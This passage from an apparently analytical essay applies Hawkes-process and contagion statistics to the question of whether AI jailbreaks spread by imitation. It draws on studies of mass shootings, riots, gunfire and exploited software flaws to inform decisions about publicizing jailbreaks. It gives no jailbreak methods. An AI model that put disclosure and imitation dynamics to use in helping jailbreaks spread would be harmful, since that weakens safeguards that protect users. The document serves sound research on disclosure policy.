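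A baseline can also be too flexible. If it follows every burst, it absorbs those caused by imitation, and the estimated branching ratio falls towards zero. Filimonov and Sornette warn that with a complicated baseline, several solutions with very different parameter values can have about the same likelihood.

A slow kernel makes imitation harder to tell apart from a changing baseline. Suppose jailbreak reports increase gradually in spring and decline in autumn. A model with no imitation and a baseline that rises and falls would fit the data. A model with a constant baseline and a lot of imitation might fit about as well if its kernel lasted for months, because each report would then raise the rate a little for a long time, and the total would drift up and down. A fast kernel is easier to tell apart from a slowly changing baseline because it predicts a jump in the rate just after each report.

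Hawkes pointed out a version of the problem in the 1971 paper that introduced the model, *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*. A self-exciting process can have exactly the same variance and correlations over time as a process whose rate varies randomly, unaffected by the events. Methods that use only those quantities, including the shortcut for the branching ratio, cannot distinguish the two.

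*Posterior concentration in spatio-temporal Hawkes processes* (Miscouridou and Sulem, 2026) proves that two Hawkes processes with different baselines or kernels produce different patterns of events. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a researcher can estimate the baseline and kernel more and more accurately by observing more independent runs of the same process.

If we could watch the same year of AI releases a thousand times, the baseline rate of jailbreaks would be the same in every run, but the first jailbreak of March would come early in some runs and late in others. Later jailbreaks would tend to shift earlier or later with it if jailbreaks trigger more jailbreaks, but not if they depend only on the releases. We can't make this comparison because we observe the year only once. Treating different AI companies as separate runs would not solve the problem, because they compete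 for the same users and sometimes release models in the same week.

When there is only one history to study, rather than repeated runs, separating contagion from a changing baseline requires assumptions. Mohler (2013), in *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data*, assumed that the baseline wanders randomly around a long-run average, and estimated it together with contagion. On simulated data without contagion, the method came close to the right answer, but in busy periods it still attributed up to a sixth of the event rate to contagion. Mohler therefore advised caution about estimates of that size in real data. In Chicago crime data, he found evidence for both contagion and a fluctuating baseline.

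Information from outside the series is more useful than a more flexible curve. Hawkes showed that if the outside trigger is observable, its correlation with the events can separate the two explanations. In *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (2025), the method accurately recovered both the baseline and the kernel from simulated counts whose baseline followed a cycle of known length. *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) lets the baseline depend on an observed quantity that varies continuously. For jailbreaks, this might be the number of people using a model, if the company would share it.

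### Similar people and risky places

Knowing who follows whom does not solve the baseline problem, because people who like breaking chatbots probably choose to follow others who do. If one forum member posts a jailbreak on Monday and a follower posts one on Tuesday, the order and the connection suggest imitation, but a shared interest could also explain both posts.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this with a question parents ask, whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey did. They might also have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind that love might make them both jump. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying. Restraining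 Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge only if there is some kind of contagion.

Similar people tend to form ties, which is called homophily. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unmeasured trait affects both people's ties and their behaviour, observational data cannot in general separate homophily from contagion. Suppose Ian and Joey became friends because they both like thrills. If Joey has jumped off a bridge, that is evidence that he likes thrills, and because they are friends, it is also evidence that Ian does and may jump next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour does not remove the problem, because it only partly reveals how much he likes thrills.

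Careful matching does not necessarily rule out other explanations for clustering. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger. The researchers matched people on 46 characteristics and compared those whose contacts had adopted the service with those whose contacts had not. Any unmeasured trait that affected both friendship and adoption could still have made contagion look stronger than it was.

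Even when ties run one way, a stronger statistical relationship in one direction does not prove influence. If influence runs only from the person followed to the follower, the relationship should be stronger in that direction, but Shalizi and Thomas found such an asymmetry in a simulated network without any influence. This can happen when the people followed differ systematically from their followers in some trait, and that trait affects behaviour differently at different levels.

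*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats a shared environment as a separate problem that is almost as hard to avoid. For jailbreakers, that environment includes model releases, outages and filter changes. Measuring every user's personality would not account for these events, though many have public dates.

Criminologists have a similar problem when they study where crimes occur. After a burglary, the risk of another nearby is higher than average. The first burglary may have "boosted" the risk, perhaps because the burglar now knows the area, or the area may be "flagged", meaning it always attracted burglars. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, argue that researchers have to estimate both effects together. Leaving out a risk factor can exaggerate the boost, and ignoring the boost distorts the estimated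 effects of the risk factors. In one of their simulations, a factor with no effect appeared to have one because triggered crimes had spilled over into its area. By the same logic, if imitations of launch-week jailbreaks continued into the second week, a model without imitation would overstate how long a release matters.

Earlier researchers had simulated burglaries with and without a boost in risk after each one, and found that the simulation with the boost matched real records better. Reinhart and Greenhouse reply that distinguishing two particular simulations does not remove the confounding in general. A simulation with no boost but better risk factors might match the records better.

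The triggering that Ko and colleagues found in gun violence may be flagging. They fitted a Hawkes model to 412,376 acts of gun violence in the United States and estimated that each one triggered 1.15 more, after a mean delay of 75.8 weeks and at a distance of little more than a mile. Their baseline could change over time but was the same everywhere in the country. The model could therefore represent a neighbourhood with persistently high violence only through triggering, and one would expect that to produce a slow, local kernel like the one they estimated. They wrote that they could not fully trust the result without comparing rival models.

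### A ladder of models

A sensible way to look for imitation in jailbreak data is to start with a statistical model that assumes none and add one explanation at a time. The first model has a constant rate of jailbreaks. The second lets the rate depend on AI model releases and other known outside events. The third adds self-excitation, to test whether it explains anything that those events do not.

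In the release example, a 52-week year would have about 237 reports. The expected log-likelihood is −338.5 with a constant rate and −198.3 with separate rates for release weeks and ordinary weeks. This gain of 140 is far more than the Akaike criterion requires for one extra parameter. Adding self-excitation after that would improve the fit only slightly, by chance. But an analyst who skipped the separate rates and fitted a Hawkes model with a constant baseline would also see a large improvement over the constant-rate model, and might never test the release explanation.

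Shalizi and Thomas similarly suggest borrowing "neutral models" from biology. A neutral model includes every relevant process except the one in question, and only a clear departure from its predictions counts as evidence for that process. To test for imitation, the neutral model should be as realistic as possible. If a model with imitation merely fits the data better than a constant-rate model, that is very weak evidence of imitation, because hardly anyone believes jailbreaks occur at a constant rate.

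The ladder should also use held-out data, with each model fitted to the earlier part of the record and scored on its predictions for the rest. Otherwise, a model may fit well only because it has many adjustable numbers. Brisley and colleagues did this with the hospital incidents, holding back the final 15% of their data. A model with only a time-of-day pattern scored −4,946.9. Adding self-excitation within each ward raised the score to −4,742.0. Adding excitation between wards raised it by about 2 more points, and including the alarm raised it by about another 4.

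Overfitting can't explain the large gain of 205 points within wards, but a changing baseline might. The baseline in all these models varied only with the hour of the day, because the researchers found no other clear seasonal pattern. A ward that was short of staff for a month, or had one unusually violent patient, would have more incidents throughout that period, so recent incidents would help predict the next one even if none triggered another.

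Ko and colleagues think that forecasting accuracy is the only criterion that matters when comparing models of very large event datasets. That seems right if the purpose is to forecast, but forecasting accuracy is not enough for deciding whether to publish a jailbreak. In the release example, a Hawkes model without release dates would forecast better than a constant rate even if no report prompted another, because a burst of reports is a good sign that a release week is under way.

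Another check, time-rescaling, tests whether a model fits the data well, not just better than other models. The analyst replaces the length of each gap between events with the number of events the model predicts for that gap. If the model is right, the rescaled gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1.

In the example, reports are typically half a day apart in release weeks and five days apart in ordinary weeks. Under a constant rate of 0.65 a day, the rescaled gaps average about 0.3 in release weeks and 3.3 in ordinary weeks, rather than 1 in both, so the model fails. Under the release-driven model, with rates of 2 a day in release weeks and 0.2 a day in ordinary weeks, they average 1 in both. The analyst should check both the distribution and the independence of the rescaled gaps because, as *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets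 via Hawkes Processes* (2026) notes, a model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

This check can detect a changing baseline. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* applied a Hawkes model to shootings in which the attacker died at the scene. The model fit the years before and after 2000 separately, but not the whole period from 1966 to 2024. The researchers concluded that the process had changed.

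But passing this goodness-of-fit test is weak evidence of imitation. Filimonov and Sornette applied it to their artificial trading data, where no event triggered any other, and it did not reject a Hawkes model with a branching ratio near 1. The test is also too lenient when analysts fit and test the model on the same data, and too strict when they test it on a separate sample, according to *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025). *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes* (2024) corrects the error rate by repeatedly resampling the data, but the corrected test still cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit.

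### Placebo dates and copied text

A more direct approach is to look at what happens after particular jailbreaks become public, but a poorly chosen comparison can mislead. In the release example, which involves no imitation, an average of 6.7 further reports arrive in the seven days after a report, compared with 4.55 in the seven days after a randomly chosen moment. The first figure is 48% higher because most reports fall in release weeks, when more reports would follow anyway.

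To correct for this, the analyst can match each publicized jailbreak with placebo dates, which are similar dates on which nothing was publicized, such as the same number of days after a different release. In the example, the average after these placebo dates would also be 6.7, so the apparent effect would disappear. If real data still showed a gap between the two averages, the release calendar could not be the whole explanation, but the gap could still come from something else that happened around the same time as the publicity. For example, if a developer accidentally weakened a filter on Tuesday, a jailbreak publicized on Wednesday and the dozen that followed could all result from that mistake.

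The same idea works with people. Shalizi and Thomas mention a study that compared the apparent influence of one contact with that of another who was just as similar but could be assumed to have no influence, so the second contact's apparent effect measured the confounding. For jailbreaks, researchers might compare users of the forum where a post appeared with users of a similar forum where it never did. If both groups began producing jailbreaks at the same time, the post was probably not the cause.

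Copied text can rule out independent discovery. Two people might well find the same weakness, but they are unlikely to write the same three paragraphs with the same spelling mistake. Either the later author must have seen the earlier text or both must have copied an older one, so it is worth searching private groups and deleted posts for an older version where possible.

Tracing copied text tends to undercount imitation because it misses imitators who write their own. It also can't show what copiers would have done without the published text, as with the hackers who pasted public prompts into Gemini.

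### Natural experiments

The most convincing evidence would come from cases where publicity varied for reasons unrelated to the jailbreaks. Sometimes a jailbreak gets little coverage because an election result or an earthquake filled the news that day. Comparing jailbreaks published on busy and quiet news days is a natural experiment, because other events change the amount of coverage roughly at random.

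Suppose jailbreaks published on quiet news days receive eight articles on average and are followed by six more jailbreaks within a month, while those published on busy news days receive three articles and are followed by five. Five extra articles then go with one extra jailbreak, or 0.2 per article. This ratio estimates the effect of coverage without a measure of how good each jailbreak was, provided that good and bad ones are equally likely to be published on busy days.

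That condition can fail because companies and researchers choose when to publish, and someone with an impressive jailbreak may wait for a quiet day. The busy news must also not affect jailbreaking in any other way. An election could reduce jailbreaking directly if would-be jailbreakers spend the night watching the results, and a major outage at an AI company is an even worse choice. Analysts can partly check these conditions by comparing jailbreaks published on busy and quiet days. The two groups should be similar in severity and in the model they target, and the number of jailbreaks in the week before publication should be about the same.

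If the condition holds, the design accounts for model releases, independent discovery and similarity between people, because none of them should differ between busy and quiet days. Researchers have used it to study the effects of news coverage in other fields. For jailbreaks, the main obstacle would be the small number of cases. With 20 jailbreaks in each group and Poisson counts, the standard error of the difference in the example is about 0.74, so a difference of one extra jailbreak could easily be due to chance. The difference would be twice its standard error with about 44 jailbreaks in each group, but more would be needed if the follow-on jailbreaks came in clusters. The follow-up period also has to be long enough to show whether the extra jailbreaks would have happened a few months later anyway.

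## Studies of shootings and riots

Researchers have much better records of violence than of jailbreaks. In 1978, Burbeck and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to riots, and since 2015 several groups have fitted Hawkes models to shootings. These groups' estimates of the branching ratio range from close to zero to above 1. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they modelled the baseline and which events they counted.

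### Mass killings and school shootings

*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) used private lists because the US government kept no comprehensive list of either. USA Today had compiled 232 mass killings from 2006 to 2013, each with at least four people killed by any means. The Brady Campaign, a gun control group, had lists of school shootings and of mass shootings in which at least three people were shot. The researchers excluded Brady mass shootings with four or more deaths because most were also in the USA Today data. The typical school shooting killed one person, and only six were also in the USA Today data, so the school shooting and USA Today samples are nearly independent.

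The model is a discrete-time Hawkes process with an exponential kernel. Its baseline is a running average of the data itself, which can follow slow changes such as a gradual rise over several years. The researchers adjusted the baseline for season and day of the week where the data showed such patterns. A likelihood ratio test compared the full model with a null model, the baseline alone, and gave p, the probability of an improvement in fit at least this large if there were no contagion.

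| Sample | Events | Branching ratio (95% interval) | Mean delay in days (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass killings | 232 | 0.28 (0.10–0.56) | 13 (5–59) | 0.004 |
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12–0.56) | 13 (4–47) | 0.002 |
| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04–0.64) | 12 (3–90) | 0.037 |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10–0.42) | 13 (5–53) | below 0.001 |
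| Mass shootings with three or fewer deaths | 373 | 0.28 (0–0.62) | 38 (0–90) | 0.18 |

By the cluster formula, a branching ratio of 0.30 means that each spontaneous mass killing with a firearm leads, directly or indirectly, to 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, further such killings. The interval allows values from 0.14 to 1.3. For school shootings, the figure is about 0.28.

The average delay is 13 days, and with an exponential kernel, more than a third of the triggered killings come later than that. The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers gun violence, incorrectly described the effect as lasting "up to 13 days".

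The effect on any single day is small. Mass killings occurred every 12.5 days on average. Based on the full-sample estimates, the chance of one on a given day is about 5.8% after a long quiet period and about 7.8% on the day after a mass killing.

Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion for shootings with few deaths, and suggested that these are too common to be sensational, which would fit the idea that publicity drives imitation. However, the estimated branching ratio for these shootings is 0.28, the same as for all mass killings, with a larger uncertainty. The data therefore can't establish whether these shootings are contagious, or whether they are less contagious than mass killings overall.

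Towers and colleagues did not measure news coverage. They say they began with a hypothesis about the media but in practice tested for contagion "by whatever means". One indirect clue to the media's role is that killings close together in time were no closer geographically than other killings. National news could produce that pattern, because it reaches the whole country at once, but so could any other national influence that lasted a week or two.

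### The two-week window

In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek analyzed the same 232 killings and found no short-term contagion. They generated 500 artificial histories, each with 232 random dates, and compared their clusters with the real ones.

In their reply, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (2018), Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez argued that this method could not have found contagion even if it existed. Lankford and Tomek's main test sorted the gaps between killings into those of up to 14 days and those that were longer. Killings occurred every 12.5 days on average, so most gaps would be under two weeks even without contagion. A constant rate without contagion predicts that 69% of gaps will be that short, the 2015 contagion model predicts 71%, and the actual figure was 71%.

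With 232 gaps, the standard error of the percentage is about three points, so that result doesn't support contagion. Reducing the error to one point would take roughly 2,100 killings, or more than 70 years of data at the rate of those years. Lankford and Tomek also compared the mean and variance of the gaps with what a constant rate predicts. This test didn't distinguish a constant rate from contagion either, because the two models have the same mean and the observed variance was well within the range that either could produce by chance.

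The models differ more in the first few days after a killing. Towers and colleagues counted the gaps between killings day by day and found more very short gaps than a constant rate predicts. The contagion model scored 260.8 on the Akaike criterion and the constant-rate model 272.3, where lower is better. The researchers then used both models, still fitted to the old data, to predict the gaps between 102 new killings from 2014 to October 2017. The contagion model again had the lower score, 313.3 against 324.9.

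Towers and colleagues are clearly right about the two-week test, and a correct prediction on new data is valuable evidence. But in the reply, their model outperforms a constant rate, which is a weak comparison. The 2015 null model was a better one because its baseline could change over time. Even with that null model, a brief nationwide rise in risk would look like contagion.

The new data also support the contagion model less than the scores suggest. Only 62% of the new gaps were under two weeks, less than either model predicted for the original data. The variance of the gaps was 148, whereas a constant rate with the same average gap would give about 180. There were extra killings within a few days of earlier ones, but over longer periods the killings were, if anything, more evenly spread than chance would make them. With 102 events, this could easily be luck.

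Lankford and Tomek also compared killings that received different amounts of public attention, and again found no short-term contagion. This comparison tests the effect of publicity more directly, but it divides an already small sample. If they used the same two-week window, it was even less likely than the first comparison to detect an effect.

King and Jacobson examined 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016 and found a steady rate, with no significant bunching in any season or year, according to the Illinois News Bureau. That is good evidence against a growing epidemic, but a Hawkes process with a constant baseline and a branching ratio of 0.3 would also have a steady long-run rate. Hornberger, King and Jacobson returned to the question in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (2025). They found no prominent contagion in public mass killings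 but some evidence of a subtle effect, according to the literature review in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*. A branching ratio of 0.3 would probably look like a subtle effect in records this small.

### Other lists and longer delays

An exponential kernel can miss contagion that fades slowly. In *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, Boyd and Molyneux (2021) therefore estimated the kernel's shape from the data, as a series of steps with breaks at points such as two weeks and three months. They fitted this model to four lists of mass shootings.

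| List | Period | Events | Branching ratio | Triggered events that came within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 2005–2013 | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford | 1999–2016 | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive | 2012–2020 | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones | 1999–2020 | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

The lists differ partly because they define a mass shooting differently. The Gun Violence Archive counts any incident in which at least four people are shot, including gang violence. Mother Jones, a magazine, uses much stricter criteria. But a real contagion process is unlikely to have nearly all its effect within two weeks on one list and nearly all of it later on another.

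Boyd and Molyneux think earlier researchers underestimated contagion because they used an exponential kernel. That may be so, but Boyd and Molyneux's own estimates are probably too high. They assumed a constant baseline, although 40% of the shootings in the Mother Jones data came in the last five years, and a model with a slow kernel can fit a rising baseline as contagion. Their estimate of 0.90 for the Brady data would mean that only one in ten of those shootings was spontaneous, which is hard to believe. They recommend using a changing baseline in future work.

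Boyd and Molyneux also let a shooting's effect depend on its number of victims. On the Gun Violence Archive list, shootings with ten or more victims triggered about 0.13 others each, compared with 0.58 to 0.87 for smaller ones. The Stanford list showed a similar drop. If publicity drives imitation, the deadliest shootings should trigger the most others, since they presumably get the most coverage. But these estimates are very uncertain, and the Brady and Mother Jones lists showed different patterns.

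*Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* examines whether an attacker's death or survival affects what happens to later attackers, using 200 public shootings from 1966 to 2024. The strongest effect was that shootings in which the attacker survived triggered shootings in which the attacker died at the scene. Each of the 72 shootings with a surviving attacker triggered an estimated 0.34 shootings in which the attacker died, or about 25 of the 128 in total. The researchers suggest that trials keep surviving attackers in the news, and that imitators want the notoriety but not the prison sentence.

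The mean delay for this effect was 20 days over the whole record. When the researchers fitted the two periods separately, it was 2.3 days before 2000 and 4.4 days after. The 20-day estimate may therefore come from assuming a constant baseline over a period in which the rate changed. The model also assumed that every branching ratio lies between 0 and 1, so it would give a small positive estimate even if there were no contagion. Its lowest estimates, 0.02 and 0.04, are therefore very little evidence of contagion.

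The researchers did not try to measure whether shootings themselves are contagious. They point out that an attacker has to plan, choose a target and acquire weapons, so a long time may pass between inspiration and attack. They cite Lankford and Silva's study of shooters who copied a particular role model. The study drew on the shooters' own statements and on similarities between the attacks. Nearly 80% of these copycats attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. For example, the attacker at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 took inspiration from the Columbine and Virginia Tech shootings, according to The Trace.

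These are probably the clearest cases of imitation in the literature, yet a Hawkes model with a mean delay of 13 days would classify almost all of them as spontaneous. A low branching ratio in such a model therefore suggests that quick imitation is rare, but imitation after longer delays could still be common.

### Measuring the coverage

James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, objected that earlier studies had not measured media attention. He told The Trace that clusters may come from outside forces such as economic conditions, and that school shootings happen only when schools are open. The 2015 model's drifting baseline and adjustments for season and weekday addressed part of this objection, but the model did not measure media attention.

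Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021), in *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, modelled mass public shootings since 2000 together with the news about them. They counted stories in more than a dozen major newspapers and on the Associated Press wire, and segments on several television news programmes. They fitted a multivariate point process, in effect a Hawkes model with cross-excitation. In this model, shootings could trigger coverage, coverage could trigger shootings, and shootings could trigger further shootings directly.

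Public shootings caused large spikes in coverage, mainly in the first three days. Coverage had little effect on later shootings in the short term. The results also appeared to rule out strong self-excitation among the shootings, but not weak self-excitation. The researchers chose not to examine imitation over years.

This is the most relevant of the shooting studies for news editors, because the researchers measured coverage instead of assuming it. It also counts only the kind of shooting that reaches a national audience, which leaves a small sample.

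Public mass shootings also nearly always receive heavy national coverage, so there are few unpublicized ones to compare them with. This makes it hard to separate statistically the effect of a shooting from the effect of the news about it. Jetter and Walker used natural disasters as a source of chance variation in coverage and found that more coverage led to more shootings. Walker told The Trace that different samples and methods could explain the differing results.

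### Gunfire in Washington

Studies of ordinary gunfire have larger samples, and their main problem is separating contagion from stable differences between neighbourhoods. In *Is Gun Violence Contagious?*, Loeffler and Flaxman (2016) used gunshot recordings from a network of microphones in Washington, D.C., from 2010 to 2012. In 2011 the network recorded 6,668 gunfire incidents in the part of the city it covered, while police recorded 577 firearm assaults in the whole city.

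Using a standard test, the researchers found that gunfire clustered at every scale they tried, from about a hundred metres and a few minutes to two kilometres and two weeks. Such clustering would be expected if most gunfire occurs on weekend nights in the same few neighbourhoods.

Loeffler and Flaxman therefore fitted a Hawkes model whose baseline accounted for where gunfire was common and how its citywide frequency changed over time. In this model, each shooting triggered only 0.13 others, after ten minutes on average and typically within about 126 metres. Counting the shootings that those triggered in turn, 100 spontaneous shootings would lead to about 15 more. The researchers think this looks more like people shooting back during a single gunfight than like violence spreading through a city.

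Ko and colleagues, who used the same baseline for the whole country, had estimated 1.15 triggered acts over many months. The difference in baselines probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates, but it may not explain all of it, because the studies used different data. Loeffler and Flaxman may also have missed some revenge shootings that followed weeks later, because their kernel had a single timescale, and the many rapid exchanges of fire could have set it at minutes.

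Public holidays had a large effect on the estimate. About 36% of recorded gunfire came in the days around New Year and the Fourth of July, and the researchers excluded it as celebratory. Including it raised the branching ratio from 0.13 to 0.43. People who fire into the air at midnight on New Year's Eve do so mostly because of the time, but the model classified much of their gunfire as contagion, as in the earlier example of a release schedule.

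Incomplete records mattered less. Loeffler and Flaxman estimated a branching ratio of 0.15 when they used emergency calls about gunshots instead of microphones. This is mildly encouraging for anyone working with partial records of jailbreaks. But the two sources overlapped heavily in Washington, where residents reported a high share of gunfire, and Loeffler and Flaxman warn that the sources might agree less elsewhere.

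### Riots as epidemics

On 27 October 2005, two young people died in a power substation in Clichy-sous-Bois, a poor suburb of Paris, while trying to escape a police patrol. Riots began there and spread across France for about three weeks. *Epidemiological modelling of the 2005 French riots* (Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues, 2018) used daily police reports from 853 municipalities and counted each act of rioting as one event, whether it was a stoning or the burning of five cars.

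They adapted the SIR model, treating people who might join a riot as susceptible and rioters as infected. Let λₖ be the expected number of riot events per day in town k, and σₖ the reserve of events that people who have not yet joined could still produce. The equations are

dλₖ/dt = −ωλₖ + σₖΨ(Λₖ)

dσₖ/dt = −σₖΨ(Λₖ)

Λₖ = Σ Wₖⱼλⱼ

The first term represents rioters stopping at a constant rate ω, after about four days on average, whether from fatigue, fear or arrest. The second represents new people joining with a probability Ψ that depends on Λₖ, the amount of rioting that people in town k perceive. Λₖ is a sum over all towns, with weights W that fall with distance. People who join leave the reserve, so each local riot eventually ends.

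The initial reserve in each town is proportional to its number of men aged 16 to 24 who had left school without a diploma. The model includes one outside shock, in Clichy-sous-Bois, and its equations must produce every other riot. With fewer than ten adjustable numbers, it reproduced the rise and fall of the riots across the country and the timing of their peaks in different places. Three of the 93 départements (administrative districts) in the national version needed their own value for how readily people joined.

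The model also predicted noticeable rioting in Fleury-Mérogis, a town for which the researchers had no police data. They searched the news and found that somebody had burned down a kindergarten there. But in Argenteuil, rioting began earlier than the model predicted. The interior minister had given a speech there two days before the deaths, and many residents of the suburbs had found it provocative.

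The rioters mostly stayed in their own neighbourhoods, but the rioting moved outwards from Clichy-sous-Bois like a wave. This is better evidence of contagion than a burst of events in one place. If towns had only been reacting to national news of the deaths, their riots should have peaked at about the same time. When the researchers ran the model without the effect of distance, it produced no wave and got the size of the riots wrong. A version in which riots could spread only to neighbouring towns also failed, because wealthier towns often lay between poor ones.

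Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues conclude that personal ties drew people in, even though everyone could follow the riots in the media. That is plausible, but the police data don't show who knew whom.

This is an epidemic model, not a Hawkes model. It calculates a smooth curve for each town and treats departures from that curve as random. If rioters in one town burn more cars on Tuesday than the curve predicts, the forecast for Wednesday stays the same, whereas in a Hawkes model it would rise. The evidence for contagion therefore comes from the shape of the curves and the order in which towns peaked, not from one event predicting the next.

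Researchers at University College London modelled the 2011 London riots, again without using a Hawkes model. Their model also treats the decision to join as contagious, but it adds where rioters went and how policing deterred them. More than half of the crimes in that year's British riots were against commercial property, and the researchers borrowed from models of shopping. People prefer to riot near home, but will travel further to a larger or more attractive retail centre. Some of the incidents in a cluster in Croydon or Clapham Junction might therefore have involved people from elsewhere. Jailbreakers can also move between chatbots, so a jump in jailbreaks of one may come partly from people who were trying to break another the week before.

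### From violence to jailbreaks

Publicity is the feature that carries over best to jailbreaks. Hardly any mass shooter has witnessed an earlier shooting in person, and a would-be jailbreaker is also likely to learn of earlier cases through the news or the internet. The French riots suggest that hearing about something may matter less than seeing people close to you do it. Jailbreakers have forums and group chats instead of neighboring suburbs. If they too are influenced more by people close to them, a post in a group of 50 friends could prompt more attempts per reader than a national headline, and an editor's restraint would prevent less imitation.

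The desire for status partly carries over to jailbreaking. Live Science's *Mass Shootings Are Contagious* reports that many experts suspect the notoriety of past killers inspires new ones. Jailbreakers want a much more innocent kind of fame, but they can also see that it is available. But a second mass shooting makes the news even if it closely resembles the first, while the second person to use a known jailbreak gets little attention. Jailbreakers who seek status therefore have a reason to find a new method, which would make the imitation harder to detect.

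In the record of 200 public mass shootings, 128 attackers died at the scene, whereas someone who tries a jailbreak spends a few minutes and might lose their account. Far more people could try one on a whim, the same evening they hear about it. Short-term contagion should therefore be more likely for jailbreaks than for mass shootings, and the weak results for shootings are poor evidence against it. There is also no reason to expect a mean delay of 13 days for jailbreaks. Because trying one is easy and carries little risk, many people would do so without any encouragement, so the baseline is likely to be higher too.

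Joining a riot is less risky than carrying out a shooting, but mainly when many others have already joined. The French model fitted the data much better when the chance of joining depended on the number of rioters rather than their share of the population. The researchers took this as a sign that people wait for safety in numbers. A jailbreaker can act alone, so a wave of jailbreaks doesn't need to reach a critical size before others find it safe to take part.

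A jailbreaker needs a technique that works, whereas rioters already know how to throw stones. A news report can leave out the jailbreak method, and readers who try to imitate it may then get only refusals. The branching ratio could therefore be high for attempts and close to zero for successes. The studies of violence can't be used to estimate how much withholding a method helps, because their data contain no comparable case.

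The developer can also change the target. The French riots faded as people stopped rioting and the supply of new recruits ran down, and no authority could have made every parked car fireproof overnight. A developer can sometimes change a model within days so that a jailbreak stops working. A wave of jailbreaks can therefore stop while many people are still eager to join it, and start again when a new model has the same weakness.

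## Studies of cyberattacks and published software flaws

Software attackers, like jailbreakers but unlike rioters, need a method that works. Their attacks also spread in similar stages to jailbreaks. A researcher publishes a flaw, somebody turns it into a working exploit, many attackers reuse the exploit, and the wave ends once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. Exploits are therefore the closest well-documented parallel to jailbreaks. Published flaws usually get a serial number, called a CVE identifier, and a dated entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

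The comparison is weakest at the last stage. Every customer has to install a software patch, and some take months, whereas the company behind a hosted chatbot can change it for everyone at once. Downloaded AI models are more like ordinary software, or worse, because old copies keep working and nobody can make their owners update.

The claim that publishing a flaw causes attacks is easily confused with the claim that attacks cause further attacks, but only the second describes self-excitation. Jailbreaking is self-exciting when users copy one another, but not when they learn a method from a researcher's paper.

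### Adding published flaws to the Hawkes model

Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, gave each claim its own term in the intensity:

λ(t) = μ + Σ a · exp(−b · (t − sₖ)) + Σ n · b · exp(−b · (t − tᵢ))

The first sum runs over the dates sₖ on which flaws became public. Each publication raises the intensity by a, and the effect fades at the rate b, so one publication directly triggers a/b attacks on average. The second sum is the usual self-excitation, with attacks at times tᵢ and a branching ratio of n. Attacks have no effect on publications in this model.

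The researchers first showed why the extra term matters by simulating attacks with a branching ratio of 0.71 and frequent shocks from outside. A model that included the dates of the shocks gave an estimate of 0.69. An ordinary Hawkes model gave 1.04, which would mean that each attack triggers more than one other on average and the number of attacks grows out of control.

They took their data on real attacks from Hackmageddon, an archive of notable, publicly reported cyberattacks that Paolo Passeri founded in 2011. They fitted the model to the 2,528 attacks of 2021, with events since 2018 as history, and tried three lists of flaws. The shortest contained only flaws linked to an attack in Hackmageddon. The next was the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have used. The longest was the NVD, restricted to flaws with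 a severity score above 5 out of 10.

| List of flaws | Flaws in 2021 | Baseline attacks per day | Attacks triggered directly by each flaw | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.70 | – | 0.61 |
| Hackmageddon | 128 | 2.71 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| KEV | 175 | 2.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| NVD | 17,829 | 2.42 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

With the NVD list, the model attributes 2.4 of the roughly seven attacks a day to the baseline, 2.0 directly to publications and 2.5 to earlier attacks. Because publications set off some of those earlier attacks, the share of all attacks that trace back to a publication, directly or indirectly, is about 46%.

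That percentage is much less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for the effect of a single flaw runs from about a sixth of the estimate to nearly double it. The model also makes the effect of a publication fade as fast as that of an attack, with a mean delay of only 13 hours, so it would hardly ever attribute an attack to a publication five days earlier.

Real exploitation can go on much longer. The flaw that appears most often in Hackmageddon, with 30 recorded attacks, was in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. Fourteen of those attacks hit multiple organizations, and these 14 ran from December 2021 to June 2022. The fitted model would have to treat the later ones as baseline events, as contagion or as responses to other flaws published that day, so in this respect it probably understates the effect of publication.

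The model may also overstate the effect of publications because its constant baseline can't account for weekly patterns. The NVD list has about 49 new flaws a day, so with such a short memory, the publication term mostly measures how many entries the database added in the last day or so. If the NVD adds fewer entries at weekends and Hackmageddon also records fewer attacks then, the estimated effect of publications will include the effect of the working week. A placebo test would help check this by replacing each day's publications with those from the same weekday a few weeks earlier or later and seeing whether the fit gets worse.

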